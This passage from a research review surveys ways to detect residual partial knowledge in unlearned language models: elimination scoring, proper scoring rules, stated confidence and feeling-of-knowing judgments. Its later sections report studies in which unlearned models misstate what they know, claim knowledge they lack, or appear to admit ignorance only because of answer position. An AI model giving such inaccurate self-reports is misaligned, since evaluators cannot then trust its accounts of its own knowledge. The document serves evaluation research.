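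The researchers ranked the models under each scheme and measured how closely each ranking matched the accuracy ranking, where 1 means an identical order. On ARC, rewording the ordinary prompt gave 0.93. Both elimination schemes gave 0.80 and answering until correct gave 0.86, so these formats changed the order more than rewording did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied for first on ARC by accuracy but came 18th in both elimination rankings. Many models were within a few points of each other on ARC, though, so small differences in score could move a model several places.

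Confidence-based marking (0.95) and negative marking (0.94) barely changed the order. On ARC and MMLU, most models reported high confidence and seldom abstained. They reported lower confidence and abstained more on SuperGPQA, which suggests some awareness of difficulty. Even on SuperGPQA, the six models with the fewest low-confidence answers were all OpenAI GPT models. Command R+, an older model from Cohere, abstained most often on all three benchmarks. Asking for a probability for every option gave 0.86, the same as answering until correct. The answer-until-correct ranking often came closest to user preferences on LLM Arena, a site where people vote between models' responses.

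The change in ranking does not show that elimination measured partial knowledge, and a comparison with ordinary answering suggests that it often missed knowledge the models had. A model could always eliminate every option except the answer it would normally give. On a four-option question, its Coombs score would equal its chance-adjusted accuracy. A model that followed the best policy with sound probabilities would score at least that high. On MMLU, all 31 models scored below their chance-adjusted accuracy.

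| Model | Accuracy on MMLU | Coombs score from eliminating all but its usual answer | Actual Coombs score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.8% | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.7% | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.4% | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Command R7B | 62.7% | 0.50 | 0.08 |

Command R7B, a small model, answered well over half of the questions correctly, but its elimination score was close to that of a blind guesser.

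A low score can mean that the model eliminated too few options or that it eliminated the right answer. *Check The Scoreboard* attributes the Llama models' low scores to reluctance to eliminate. Formatting may explain some of Llama 3.1 70B's low scores. On MMLU, it scored 0.14 under the scheme without a penalty and 0.32 under Coombs's rule. Coombs's rule can only lower the score for the same responses, so the model evidently responded differently to the two prompts, which differed mainly in the scoring they described. It also scored zero on ARC when asked to give probabilities, although it answered 88.5% of those questions correctly in the ordinary format.

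Models can also contradict themselves by eliminating the answer they chose in the ordinary format. *Check The Scoreboard* found that larger models, and models that reason at length before answering, were generally more consistent than weaker ones from the same family. In the earlier *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023) asked GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2 and Falcon to reason towards the wrong options on four sets of questions. The models always did worse at this than at choosing the right answer, and the two approaches agreed with each other less often than repeated runs of the same approach did.

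Elimination did somewhat better on the hardest questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 42.7% of the SuperGPQA questions correctly, or 47.7% with a reworded prompt, and had a Coombs score of 0.495. A model that always eliminates all but one answer cannot have a Coombs score higher than its accuracy, so Haiku was probably ruling out distractors on questions it would have got wrong, although its score was only 0.018 higher than its accuracy with the reworded prompt.

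When asked to answer until correct, some models repeated an answer after the tester had rejected it. GPT-5 Nano had one of the lowest rates of changing its answer on ARC and SuperGPQA. On MMLU, where its accuracy was 87.4%, its answer-until-correct score was 0.88, below the 0.92 it would have scored by picking at random after each wrong answer. When a model repeats rejected answers, its score no longer gives the rank of the right answer. The format also required about 46,000 input tokens for a typical SuperGPQA question, compared with 1,600 for the ordinary format, and three models could not finish in the time allowed.

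### Reluctance to eliminate after unlearning

No published study appears to have used elimination testing or answering until correct on an unlearned model, so the effect of unlearning on how readily a model eliminates options is unknown. One result suggests that this effect could matter a great deal.

Reisizadeh and colleagues added a fifth option to the WMDP biology questions, an apology for not knowing the answer. The original model chose it on 12.4% of questions. This rose to 62.5% after unlearning with RMU and 94.2% after Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), a method that trains a model to make unwanted text less likely. The software determined each choice by comparing the probabilities of the options' wording, so the models wrote nothing. The increase may reflect lost knowledge, or the training may have made apologies more likely regardless of what knowledge remains. If a model that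 had kept its knowledge but learned to apologize left every question on an elimination test blank, it would score zero, the same as a model with no knowledge.

A tester can avoid this by using the 1/n rule to calculate eliminations from the option probabilities instead of asking the model for them. In *PoE*, Ma and Du (2023) tried a simpler version with a 3-billion-parameter model on eight reasoning tasks. They dropped the lowest-scoring option, and the right answer remained 91.9% of the time. The model's final accuracy was 68.7%, so it often ranked the right answer above last place without choosing it.

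More recent work also supports using the model's ranking of the options rather than its verdict on each one. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) studied three models built for making choices, on questions with several correct options. The models often ranked every correct option above every distractor, but selecting options above a fixed probability recovered the exact correct set less often. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option did worse still in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. Asking the model about each option in an elimination test could lose information in the same way.

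Eliminations calculated from option probabilities would still miss knowledge that unlearning had hidden from those probabilities. Prompted eliminations would miss that knowledge too, along with anything the model failed to report. A clearly positive Coombs score is therefore good evidence that knowledge remains, provided the model cannot answer the questions from cues in their wording, but a score near zero is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone. Giving the original model the same test would help interpret the result, because if that model also scored near zero despite high accuracy, the format would be failing to measure knowledge even before unlearning.

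## Confidence-weighted and probability scoring

An elimination test records which options an examinee thinks unlikely, but not how unlikely. Examinees can give more detail by choosing one answer and rating their confidence in it, or by giving a probability for every option. Confidence in one answer reveals little about what the examinee knows about the other options, and much partial knowledge is about those options.

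### Confidence in one chosen answer

In *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science*, Gardner-Medwin describes a scheme for medical students at University College London. After each answer, the student picks a confidence level from 1 to 3, which sets the mark for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one. The online course platform Moodle lists the same marks today in its user guide, *Using certainty-based marking*.

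| Level | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Expected mark | Best level when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | p | below 2/3 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 4p − 2 | between 2/3 and 4/5 |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | 9p − 6 | above 4/5 |

Here p is the student's probability that the chosen answer is right. The expected mark is p at level 1, 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 at level 2, and 9p − 6 at level 3. Levels 1 and 2 have the same expected mark at p = 2/3, and levels 2 and 3 at p = 4/5. The student should therefore choose level 1 when p is below 2/3, level 2 when it is between 2/3 and 4/5, and level 3 when it is higher. A student cannot expect to gain by overstating or understating their confidence.

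The scheme rewards honest reporting of confidence, but it is coarse. On a question with four options, the probability of the favourite answer can lie anywhere from 0.25 to 1, and any probability below 2/3 gets level 1. The half-knowing model chooses B, with a probability of 0.47, and scores 0, which is no better than the ignorant model, which also uses level 1 and averages 0.25. The knowing model scores +3 and the misinformed model −6. The marks therefore separate misinformation from ignorance, which accuracy does not, but they fail to detect the half-knowing model's partial knowledge.

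Gardner-Medwin's trial used true-or-false questions. With only two options, the favourite answer always has a probability of at least 0.5, so level 1 covers a much narrower range of probabilities. A tester could get a similar benefit by splitting a four-option question into four statements ("the answer is A", and so on) and having the model mark each one true or false. The half-knowing model would reject C and D with high confidence and answer A and B with low confidence, scoring 7 marks out of 12. The knowing model would score 12, the ignorant model 4 and the misinformed model −6. But this takes four questions instead of one, and *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* found that models often do worse when asked about each option separately.

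### A probability for every option

In 1965, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti wrote, "Partial knowledge exists. To detect it is necessary and feasible." Leclercq and Poumay (2004), in *Objective Assessment of Subjectivity*, quote this as the rationale for their work on student confidence. De Finetti wanted examinees to give each option a probability, with the probabilities summing to one. Poizner and colleagues explain that he wanted to find out how much an examinee knew, rather than to draw a line between knowing and guessing.

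The difficulty was finding a score that would make examinees report what they believed. Shuford and Massengill (1966), in *Decision-Theoretic Psychometrics*, report that researchers in Japan, Europe and the United States solved this problem independently. Shuford, Albert and Massengill brought the solutions together in a 1966 paper and called the methods "admissible probability measurement". Statisticians now call the scores proper scoring rules. Examinees get the best expected score under these rules by reporting their true probabilities. Shuford and Massengill also analysed six ways of scoring a test and concluded that only probability measurement satisfactorily separated guessing from higher states of knowledge.

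The simplest rule scores an examinee by the probability it gave to the right answer, but this rule is not proper. If the half-knowing model reported its probabilities honestly, its expected score would be 0.45² + 0.47² + 0.04² + 0.04², or about 0.43. If it put everything on B, its expected score would be 0.47. An examinee trying to maximize its score would therefore exaggerate its confidence in B, and the tester would lose the information about A.

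The quadratic rule, or Brier score, removes this incentive. For each option, the tester subtracts 1 from the reported probability if the option is right, or 0 if it is wrong, and squares the result. The score is the sum of these squares. It ranges from 0, when the right answer gets all the probability, to 2, when a single wrong answer does.

To see why honesty is best, suppose that an examinee believes option i has probability pᵢ but reports rᵢ. The option is right with probability pᵢ and then adds (rᵢ − 1)² to the score. Otherwise it adds rᵢ². The expected score is

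Σ [pᵢ(rᵢ − 1)² + (1 − pᵢ)rᵢ²] = Σ (rᵢ − pᵢ)² + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The last sum depends only on the examinee's beliefs, so the reported probabilities don't affect it. The sum of (rᵢ − pᵢ)² is zero when every reported probability equals the believed one, and positive otherwise. Since a lower score is better, the examinee does best by reporting the probabilities they believe.

The logarithmic rule is also proper. It uses only the probability reported for the right answer. On a four-option question, the tester can express it as information over chance, measured in bits:

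information = log₂(probability of the right answer / 0.25)

An examinee who assigns a probability of 0.25 to each of four options scores 0 bits. Correctly ruling out two options and splitting the probability evenly between the other two scores 1 bit, and being certain of the right answer scores 2 bits. Assigning zero probability to the right answer would score minus infinity, so Shuford, Albert and Massengill used a truncated version of the score, which limits the loss.

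| Model | Probability of the right answer | Gardner-Medwin mark | Brier score (lower is better) | Information over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing | 0.91 | +3 | 0.01 | +1.86 bits |
| Half-knowing | 0.45 | 0 | 0.53 | +0.85 bits |
| Ignorant | 0.25 | 0.25 on average | 0.75 | 0 bits |
| Misinformed | 0.02 | −6 | 1.77 | −3.64 bits |

Both proper rules place the half-knowing model between the ignorant and knowing models, but they treat the distractors differently. If the half-knowing model kept 0.45 on A but spread the rest evenly over B, C and D, its information score would stay at 0.85 bits, while its Brier score would improve from 0.53 to 0.40. The Brier score penalizes a strong belief in one wrong answer more than weak beliefs in three, even though the model with the strong belief has ruled out C and D. For residual knowledge, the logarithmic score is easier to interpret because it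 depends only on how far the right answer's probability is above chance.

### Why an average can hide partial knowledge

Testers usually average scores over all the questions, which can make a model with substantial partial knowledge look ignorant. A model loses 3.64 bits on each question where it is misinformed, which cancels the gains from more than four half-known questions. A model that half-knew 81% of the answers and was misinformed about the other 19% would average zero bits, the same as the ignorant model. With the Brier score, this happens at about 82% and 18%.

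Unlearning can produce even larger losses. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people and then made them unlearn some. On GPT-2 Small, a model that had never learned the facts gave the right city an average log-probability of −9 (natural log). The unlearned versions averaged between −28 and −46. Some of the drop was general damage, since unlearning with NPO also lowered the figure for people none of the models had learned about. But the figure dropped further for the forgotten people in every unlearned model.

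These are probabilities over all possible tokens, so they do not convert directly into option probabilities. They do suggest that an average logarithmic score could make an unlearned model look misinformed. A score far below that of a reference model that never learned the facts may instead be a trace of the original knowledge, as may a Coombs score well below zero.

Leclercq and Poumay report the whole spread of answers rather than averaging over- and underconfidence, which they compare to claiming to be on time "in average" after arriving half an hour early on some days and half an hour late on others. In one of their studies, 3,905 students entering university in French-speaking Belgium answered 45 vocabulary questions and gave each answer a certainty from 0% to 100%. Of the answers, 33% were right with a certainty above 50%, which the researchers call usable knowledge, and 20% were wrong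 with a certainty above 50%, which they call dangerous knowledge. The other 47% were too uncertain to be usable.

A tester who has a probability for every option can report the share of questions on which the right answer's probability is well above, near or well below chance. These shares need a baseline, because a model with strong preferences unrelated to the truth will sometimes favour the right answer by luck. The tester can get one by scoring the same probabilities against randomly picked answers. In the mixed example above, the right answer has a probability above 0.25 on 81% of the questions, while the figure for randomly picked answers would be about 45%, so the model has partial knowledge that could not be seen in the average.

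As with Coombs scores, an average clearly above zero is still good evidence of knowledge, because a model with no information about which option is right has an expected average of at most zero bits, whatever probabilities it reports.

### Reliability, validity and caution in people

In an experiment comparing scoring methods, Poizner and colleagues gave 507 students fact sheets on obscure subjects, such as the construction of Kentucky rifles. Each sheet had enough information to rule out one to four of a question's five options. An ordinary test would have needed 1.63 times as many questions to match the reliability of probability scoring, and 1.52 times as many to match a method in which students ranked the options. Ranking is simpler and gave most of the benefit. Probability scoring was also easier to misuse. The researchers excluded two of the 169 students in the probability-scoring group,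 who had misunderstood the method or not cooperated, because their answers substantially lowered its reliability.

The largest body of data on confidence marking comes from UCL. *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) covers 17 medical exams, each with 250 to 300 true-or-false questions and more than 300 students. A standard measure of reliability rose from 88.7% with ordinary marking to 92.4% with confidence marking. *Optimisation of certainty-based assessment scores* (Gardner-Medwin, 2013) estimates that, for exams of this kind, confidence marking improves reliability as much as adding 57% more questions would.

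Confidence is partly a matter of personality, and a test that measured personality could also be very consistent, so greater reliability does not prove that a test measures knowledge better. Gardner-Medwin partly addressed this problem in the 2006 analysis by splitting each exam in half and using the score on one half to predict ordinary accuracy on the other. Confidence-marked scores predicted accuracy on the other half better than ordinary accuracy did (correlations of 0.829 and 0.814). The gain in validity is small, and Gardner-Medwin also designed the scheme.

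Under a proper scoring rule, reporting confidence honestly is the best strategy only for examinees who want to maximize their average score. A cautious student may accept a lower average to avoid a heavy loss. For an answer with a 0.85 probability of being correct, for instance, the expected mark is 1.65 at level 3 and 1.40 at level 2, but a wrong answer loses six marks at level 3 and only two at level 2. In the 2006 data, correcting for underconfidence after the exam would have raised the score by more than two percentage points on 18% of papers, while correcting for overconfidence would have done so on only 3.1%. This is consistent with caution, although students may also have underestimated what they knew.

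Leclercq and Poumay saw a clearer case of strategic reporting under an earlier scoring system of theirs, which had 12 possible values. Some students gave every answer a certainty of 60% because that seemed to offer the best score for the least risk, so their reports contained no information about which answers they knew.

Most students can report their confidence fairly well after practice. In Gardner-Medwin's first trial, a self-test with 376 physiology questions, students were right on 56%, 71% and 83% of answers at the low, middle and high confidence levels. Each figure is within the range where choosing that level gives the highest expected score. The students were volunteers, so they may have judged their confidence better than their classmates would have.

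### Stated probabilities in language models

A language model can also state its confidence as a number. These stated probabilities are useful when a tester has no access to logits, but they can differ from the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options, because the model generates the number as ordinary text. Including a proper scoring rule in the prompt may not help. The proof that such a rule rewards honest reporting assumes an examinee who tries to get the best score, and a model may not respond to the rule that way.

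The format of the request makes a large difference to the score. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, asked models either for confidence in one answer or for probabilities over all the possible answers. They calculated a Brier score for the chosen answer alone, so their figures are not comparable with those in the table above. On three multiple-choice tests, asking for all the probabilities improved the average score from 0.263 to 0.163 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.426 to 0.247 for Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. Accuracy hardly changed. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out that Qwen3-4B did worse with this method on a set of olympiad mathematics problems.

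Wang and colleagues also trained models with a reward that included the Brier score, so the rule directly affected what the models reported. For Qwen3-4B, this improved the scores to 0.340 for single-answer confidence and 0.228 for full probabilities. A tester should be wary of doing the same with an unlearned model, since the training would change the model being tested.

Without such training, stated confidence is often too high. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites work in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, compared stated confidence with confidence calculated from option probabilities on the same questions. On MMLU-Pro, a hard ten-option test, five small open models were right only 16%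 to 29% of the time. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their calculated confidence. On easier tests the differences were smaller and went in both directions. Unlearned models are also meant to score near chance, so the results on the hard test are more relevant to them.

Overstatement of this size could erase the evidence of partial knowledge. If the half-knowing model overstated its confidence in B by 25 points, it would report 0.72, leaving at most 0.28 for A. Its information score would fall from 0.85 bits to 0.16 or less, and its Gardner-Medwin mark would fall from 0 to −2.

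In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three models to predict how people in different countries would answer survey questions, then compared the full set of percentages each model stated with its option probabilities. The option with the highest stated percentage differed from the one with the highest option probability on 37% of questions, and the stated percentages were much more evenly spread. An even spread can be an accurate forecast of people's opinions, so the disagreement may be larger or smaller on factual questions.

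Some of the mismatch may come from how testers measure the token probabilities. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each model's answer and stated confidence fixed and changed only the text that came before the answer when they measured its probability. The average probability rose from 0.15 after a bare question to 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing this text changed whether stated confidence or token probability was better calibrated. Testers who compare stated and option probabilities should therefore use the same prompt for both as far as possible.

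Kim and Kang also gave models an answer and asked how likely it was to be right. The stated confidence barely separated right answers from plausible wrong ones, and it was biased towards the models' own mistakes. This is a serious weakness for measuring partial knowledge, because a model with partial knowledge is undecided between a right answer and a plausible wrong one.

Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, conclude from earlier studies that token probabilities tend to separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones better than stated confidence does. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that a model's internal activations just after its answer explained 38% of the variation in its stated confidence beyond what token probabilities could explain. Stated confidence therefore reflects more than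 token probabilities and may add useful information, which is a reason to collect both.

Testers also need to count the replies that contain no usable number. With one prompt wording, Karmakar and Chatterjee could extract a confidence value from fewer than 5% of Mistral-7B's replies on three of five datasets. Testers who dropped such replies without reporting it would be scoring the model on a small and possibly unusual set of questions.

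### Self-report after unlearning

No published study seems to compare stated and option probabilities in a model before and after unlearning. The nearest evidence is from *Unlearners Can Lie*, which tested whether unlearned models admit that they don't know the answers to WMDP biology questions. The original model refused to answer or expressed uncertainty on 1.85% of open-ended questions, and the RMU model on 1.36%. When the multiple-choice questions included an "I don't know" option, the original model chose it 3.30% of the time and the RMU model only 8.79%. RMU removes most of a model's above-chance accuracy on these questions, so the model lost more measured knowledge than it reported losing.

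*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) proposed that RMU lowers a model's token confidence by making its logits more random. If this also flattens the option probabilities but the model still writes as confidently as before, unlearning would widen the gap between those probabilities and the confidence of its writing. This is plausible but untested.

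NPO and similar methods cause a different problem. Models trained with them can favor an answer because of its position, which a tester could easily mistake for an admission of ignorance. *Unlearners Can Lie* found that these models chose "I don't know" very often when it was always the last option, but chose an irrelevant sentence about the weather about as often when it took the same place. When the researchers shuffled the positions, the NPO model picked "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.7% of the time, close to the 20% expected from random choice among five options.

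Developers can also train a model to say it does not know, which makes its self-report even harder to interpret. A model trained with one method in the same study often refused open-ended questions but still scored well on multiple-choice questions about the same material. When the researchers applied this training after RMU, the model refused 63.4% of questions, but only 26.2% both initially and when asked again.

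A tester could check for these effects by collecting stated and option probabilities from the original model, the unlearned model and a reference model, on the hazardous subject and an unrelated one. If the stated and option probabilities diverged only in the unlearned model, and only on the hazardous subject, the unlearning would be the likely cause, and the stated probabilities would be an unreliable measure of what the model still knew.

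## Feeling-of-knowing judgments

Someone who cannot recall a name may still feel sure they would recognise it. Psychologists call this a feeling of knowing. They measure it by asking people who failed to answer a question to predict whether they would recognise the answer. Unlike the stated probabilities in the previous section, this prediction does not require a list of options.

### Hart's procedure

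Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, introduced the standard procedure, which has three steps.

1. The person tries to recall the answer to a general-knowledge question, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. If they succeed, the experimenter moves on to another question.
2. If they fail, they judge whether they would recognise the answer among several options.
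3. They then take a multiple-choice test on the same question, with options such as Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter.

Hart ran two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, and concluded that the feeling of knowing is a relatively accurate indicator of what is in memory. The groups were small, but dozens of later experiments used the same procedure or a variant. *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning* (Nelson, Gerler and Narens, 1984) reports that the usual finding is that the predictions are reliably better than chance but far from perfect.

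### The gamma correlation

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of these predictions with a statistic called gamma. Suppose a person fails to recall the answers to 100 questions, gives half of the questions a high judgment and half a low one, and then takes the recognition test.

| Judgment | Recognised | Not recognised |
|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 20 |
| Low | 15 | 35 |

Gamma compares every recognised answer with every unrecognised one, leaving out pairs with the same judgment. A pair counts as agreeing if the recognised answer had the higher judgment. Here 30 × 35 = 1,050 pairs agree and 20 × 15 = 300 disagree, so

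gamma = (1,050 − 300) / (1,050 + 300) = 0.56

Gamma runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that the judgments do not predict recognition. Adding one to gamma and halving the result gives the share of pairs in the right order, which is 78% in this example.

Gamma takes only the order of confidence ratings into account, so a person who is far too confident about every question can still have a high gamma if they are more confident about the answers they later recognise than about those they don't.

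Lucky guesses on the recognition test lower gamma. If the person in the example either recognised an answer or guessed blindly among four options, they recognised about 23 of the answers with high judgments and 3 with low judgments. Without the guesses, gamma would be 0.85.

Nelson and colleagues point out that people can pass a recognition test by eliminating the distractors, whereas a feeling of knowing concerns only the right answer. They treated elimination as a source of noise, but a test of a model's partial knowledge should also detect the ability to rule out wrong answers, and feeling-of-knowing judgments may miss it.

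### Where the feeling comes from

Hart thought memory has a monitor that can detect whether an answer is stored, even when the person cannot retrieve it. Koriat (1995), in *Our Knowledge of Our Own Knowledge*, calls this the trace-access view and compares the monitor to a computer's directory, which lists the files on a disk without their contents.

Koriat rejects the view that people have direct access to what they have stored. In his accessibility model, set out in full in *How Do We Know That We Know?* (Koriat, 1993), a feeling-of-knowing judgment reflects how much related information comes to mind when a person tries to retrieve the answer, whether that information is right or wrong. These judgments are usually accurate because most of what comes to mind is right, but they mislead when it is wrong.

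Koriat describes trying to recall who wrote a book on thinking and producing only the letters W, N and perhaps S. A friend suggested Wason, who had edited a different book on the subject. The author was McKellar, so the letters had come from the wrong name.

In a 1975 experiment by Koriat, American students matched pairs of opposites in Thai, Kannada and Yoruba with their English translations. They were right 58.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 66% for the matches they felt surest about and 53.6% for those they called totally wild guesses. The students had presumably never learned these words, so a monitor would have had no stored translation to detect, yet their ratings still predicted accuracy. Even the wild guesses were slightly better than chance, which suggests that people can have weak knowledge without being aware of it.

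Koriat (1995) found that feeling-of-knowing judgments are higher when answers come to mind more easily, regardless of how people later perform on the recognition test.

If the trace-access view holds for a model, a high judgment in a test of residual knowledge is evidence that the model still has the answer, but if the accessibility view holds, it shows only that the question brought up a lot of material. In that case, a misinformed model might give the highest judgments, because a wrong answer comes up strongly.

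### Relearning and item difficulty

Nelson and colleagues tested whether the judgments predict anything besides recognition. In their first experiment, 32 students answered general-knowledge questions until they had missed 21, then ranked those questions by how likely they were to recognise the answer. The experimenters told the students they had missed all 21, so that nobody would rank a question highly just because they believed their wrong guess was correct. The gamma correlation between the rankings and performance on a four-option recognition test averaged 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.43.

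For other questions, the experimenters flashed the answer on a screen for slightly longer each time until the student could read it. Students needed somewhat fewer flashes for answers they had ranked highly. Students who were good at predicting recognition were not noticeably better at predicting the number of flashes, so the two tests seem to measure different aspects of memory.

In the second experiment, the judgments also predicted relearning. Students saw each missed question with its answer, then tried to recall all the answers. They did better on the answers they had expected to recognise. Faster relearning of lost material is known as savings, and a later section covers its use in testing models.

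*A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance* (Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues, 1986) tested whether people's judgments contain information that an outsider would lack. It compared three ways of predicting how 168 students would do on questions they had missed. The last column converts gamma into the share of pairs in the right order.

| Predictor | Average gamma | Pairs in the right order |
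|---|---|---|
| Share of other people who recalled the answer | 0.38 | 69% |
| The student's own judgment | 0.28 | 64% |
| Average judgment of other people who missed the question | 0.12 | 56% |

The students' own judgments predicted their performance better than other people's judgments did, so they reflected something about the individual. Question difficulty was a better predictor than either, with a clear advantage on the recognition tests and none for relearning. Students who repeated some of their judgments gave the same one 83% of the time, and nearly all the changes were between questions they had ranked close together, so inconsistency does not explain the result.

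Testers would need a similar baseline for models. An unlearned model's judgments reveal little about what that particular model has kept if testers can predict its results just as well from the share of other models that answer each question correctly.

### The procedure for a language model

A tester could adapt Hart's procedure as follows, using the question about Kazakhstan.

1. Ask for the capital of Kazakhstan without giving options, and keep the question only if the model answers wrongly. The partial model, which slightly prefers Almaty to Astana, would probably answer "Almaty".
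2. Tell the model that its answer was wrong, and ask whether it could pick the right one from a list of four. The tester can read the judgment from the probabilities of the two possible replies. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, do this for a slightly different question with the formula P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).
3. Give the model the four options and see how it does. Over many missed questions, calculate gamma.

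The partial model would also fail an ordinary recognition test, because Almaty is still its top answer. To detect partial knowledge, the tester should use a finer score in step 3, such as the rank of the right answer or the Coombs score. Gamma works with any score that can be put in order.

The main advantage of this method is that step 2 does not require an answer key. A tester could ask for judgments on questions too hazardous to publish with their answers, or on questions that no expert has answered. The tester would still need a key for some questions to check the accuracy of the model's judgments. They could measure gamma on questions that are safe to write out in full, then collect only judgments on the rest. This assumes that the judgments are about as accurate on both sets.

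The procedure also requires that models can recognise answers they fail to produce. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, provide good evidence that they can. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the text that preceded it in the source. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not reliably recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. Models were worse at answering questions that reversed the order in which the source presented a fact, but no worse at recognising the answers among four options. The researchers did not ask the models to predict which answers they would recognise, so the study covers Hart's first and third steps but not the second.

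### How well models predict their own knowledge

Researchers have asked models for similar predictions since at least 2022, when *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al.) studied P(IK), the probability that a model knows the answer to a question. Most later work also asks whether a model can answer, not whether it would recognise the answer after failing, and usually includes questions the model gets right. The task therefore differs from Hart's and is probably easier, because a model can do well by telling easy questions from hard ones.

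In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) used each question from the trivia test TriviaQA in two separate conversations with a model. In one they asked for the answer, and in the other they asked whether the model knew it. The table gives results for three commercial models, all since superseded. The third and fourth columns are calculated from the ratios they report.

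| Model | Accuracy | Claimed to know, when right | Claimed to know, when wrong | Accuracy when it claimed not to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 95% | 77% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 88% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 84% | 53% | 82% |

All three models claimed knowledge more often when they were right, but they also claimed it for most of the questions they got wrong. A model's claim not to know something is also poor evidence that the knowledge is absent. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 claimed not to know an answer, it still got the question right 82% of the time, partly because it could answer nearly every question on the test. An unlearned model's denials might be more reliable on the subject it was meant to forget.

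Park and colleagues summarise each model's performance with d′ (d-prime), which measures the gap between the third and fourth columns after adjusting for a general tendency to say yes. Zero is chance, 1 is moderate and 2.5 or more is close to perfect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95, GPT 5.2 scored 0.94 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.68. Five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters scored between 0.04 and 0.64. Much unlearning research uses models of about this size, whose judgments may be too inaccurate to be worth collecting. Park and colleagues raised all five scores to between 0.89 and 1.02 with extra training, but, as with stated probabilities, such training would change the model under test.

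*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models to rate their chance of solving each problem before they began, and found that they were more accurate on problems they had rated higher. The paper calls this rating a feeling of knowing, although it concerns success at reasoning rather than recognition after failed recall. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models predict their own success better than chance but with limited accuracy, especially on difficult or unfamiliar problems. It found little work on how models judge their own memory.

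### When familiarity passes for knowledge

The method's main weakness is that a model may give a high judgment because it knows the topic, without knowing the answer. Fu and colleagues show how large this effect can be. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to judge whether it could answer trivia questions, then placed short texts before 1,460 questions. They removed any text that contained the right answer.

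| Text before the question | Average judgment (0 to 1) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 40.8% |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.30 | 43.6% |
| Related sentences, correct | 0.68 | 51.0% |
| Related sentences, incorrect | 0.77 | 39.7% |

False statements about the topic raised the model's feeling-of-knowing judgment more than true ones did, even though its accuracy fell slightly when it saw the false ones. Unrelated sentences halved the judgment, although accuracy rose a little.

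Fu and colleagues also looked at 1,149 questions that the model got wrong in all 16 attempts. Its average judgment was 0.41 when its wrong answers varied widely, but 0.81 when it nearly always gave the same one. Koriat's account predicts this, because it holds that a wrong answer that comes up readily raises the judgment just as a right one would. The researchers did not run the same tests on the untrained model, so the training may have caused some of this sensitivity.

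Familiarity is likely to be a serious problem for feeling-of-knowing judgments after unlearning. Developers try to remove hazardous knowledge while keeping general biology, so a successfully unlearned model should still recognise the vocabulary of a hazardous question. Its judgments could stay high even if it had lost every answer.

Comparing questions within a narrow topic can reduce the problem, because familiarity with the topic would affect them all about equally. The tester could sort the questions by whether the original model answered them correctly, then see whether the unlearned model gives higher judgments to the ones the original model got right. Those questions would probably be easier on average, so the tester should also collect judgments from a reference model that never learned the material. A larger difference between the two groups' judgments in the unlearned model than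 in the reference model would suggest that some trace of the original knowledge remained.

### Judgments after a model's knowledge changes

No published study appears to have run Hart's full procedure on an unlearned model. The closest evidence comes from models that gained knowledge. Fu and colleagues trained seven models on new facts and measured how well the models' judgments separated questions they could answer from questions they could not. They used AUROC, the probability that a question the model answers correctly gets a higher judgment than one it answers wrongly, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Accuracy rose in all seven models, but AUROC fell in six, with the largest drop in Qwen2.5-3B, from 0.74 to 0.52.

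In another experiment, the researchers trained a model's judgments once and then updated its knowledge twice more. After the first round, the model claimed to know the answer to 46% of the questions it got wrong. By the third round, this had risen to 75%. Retraining the judgments after each update brought the figure down to 20%.

If judgments also lag behind when a model loses knowledge, an unlearned model might still report knowing answers it has lost, and a tester could mistake these reports for evidence of residual knowledge. The tester also could not assume that the judgments are as accurate after unlearning as they were in the original model.

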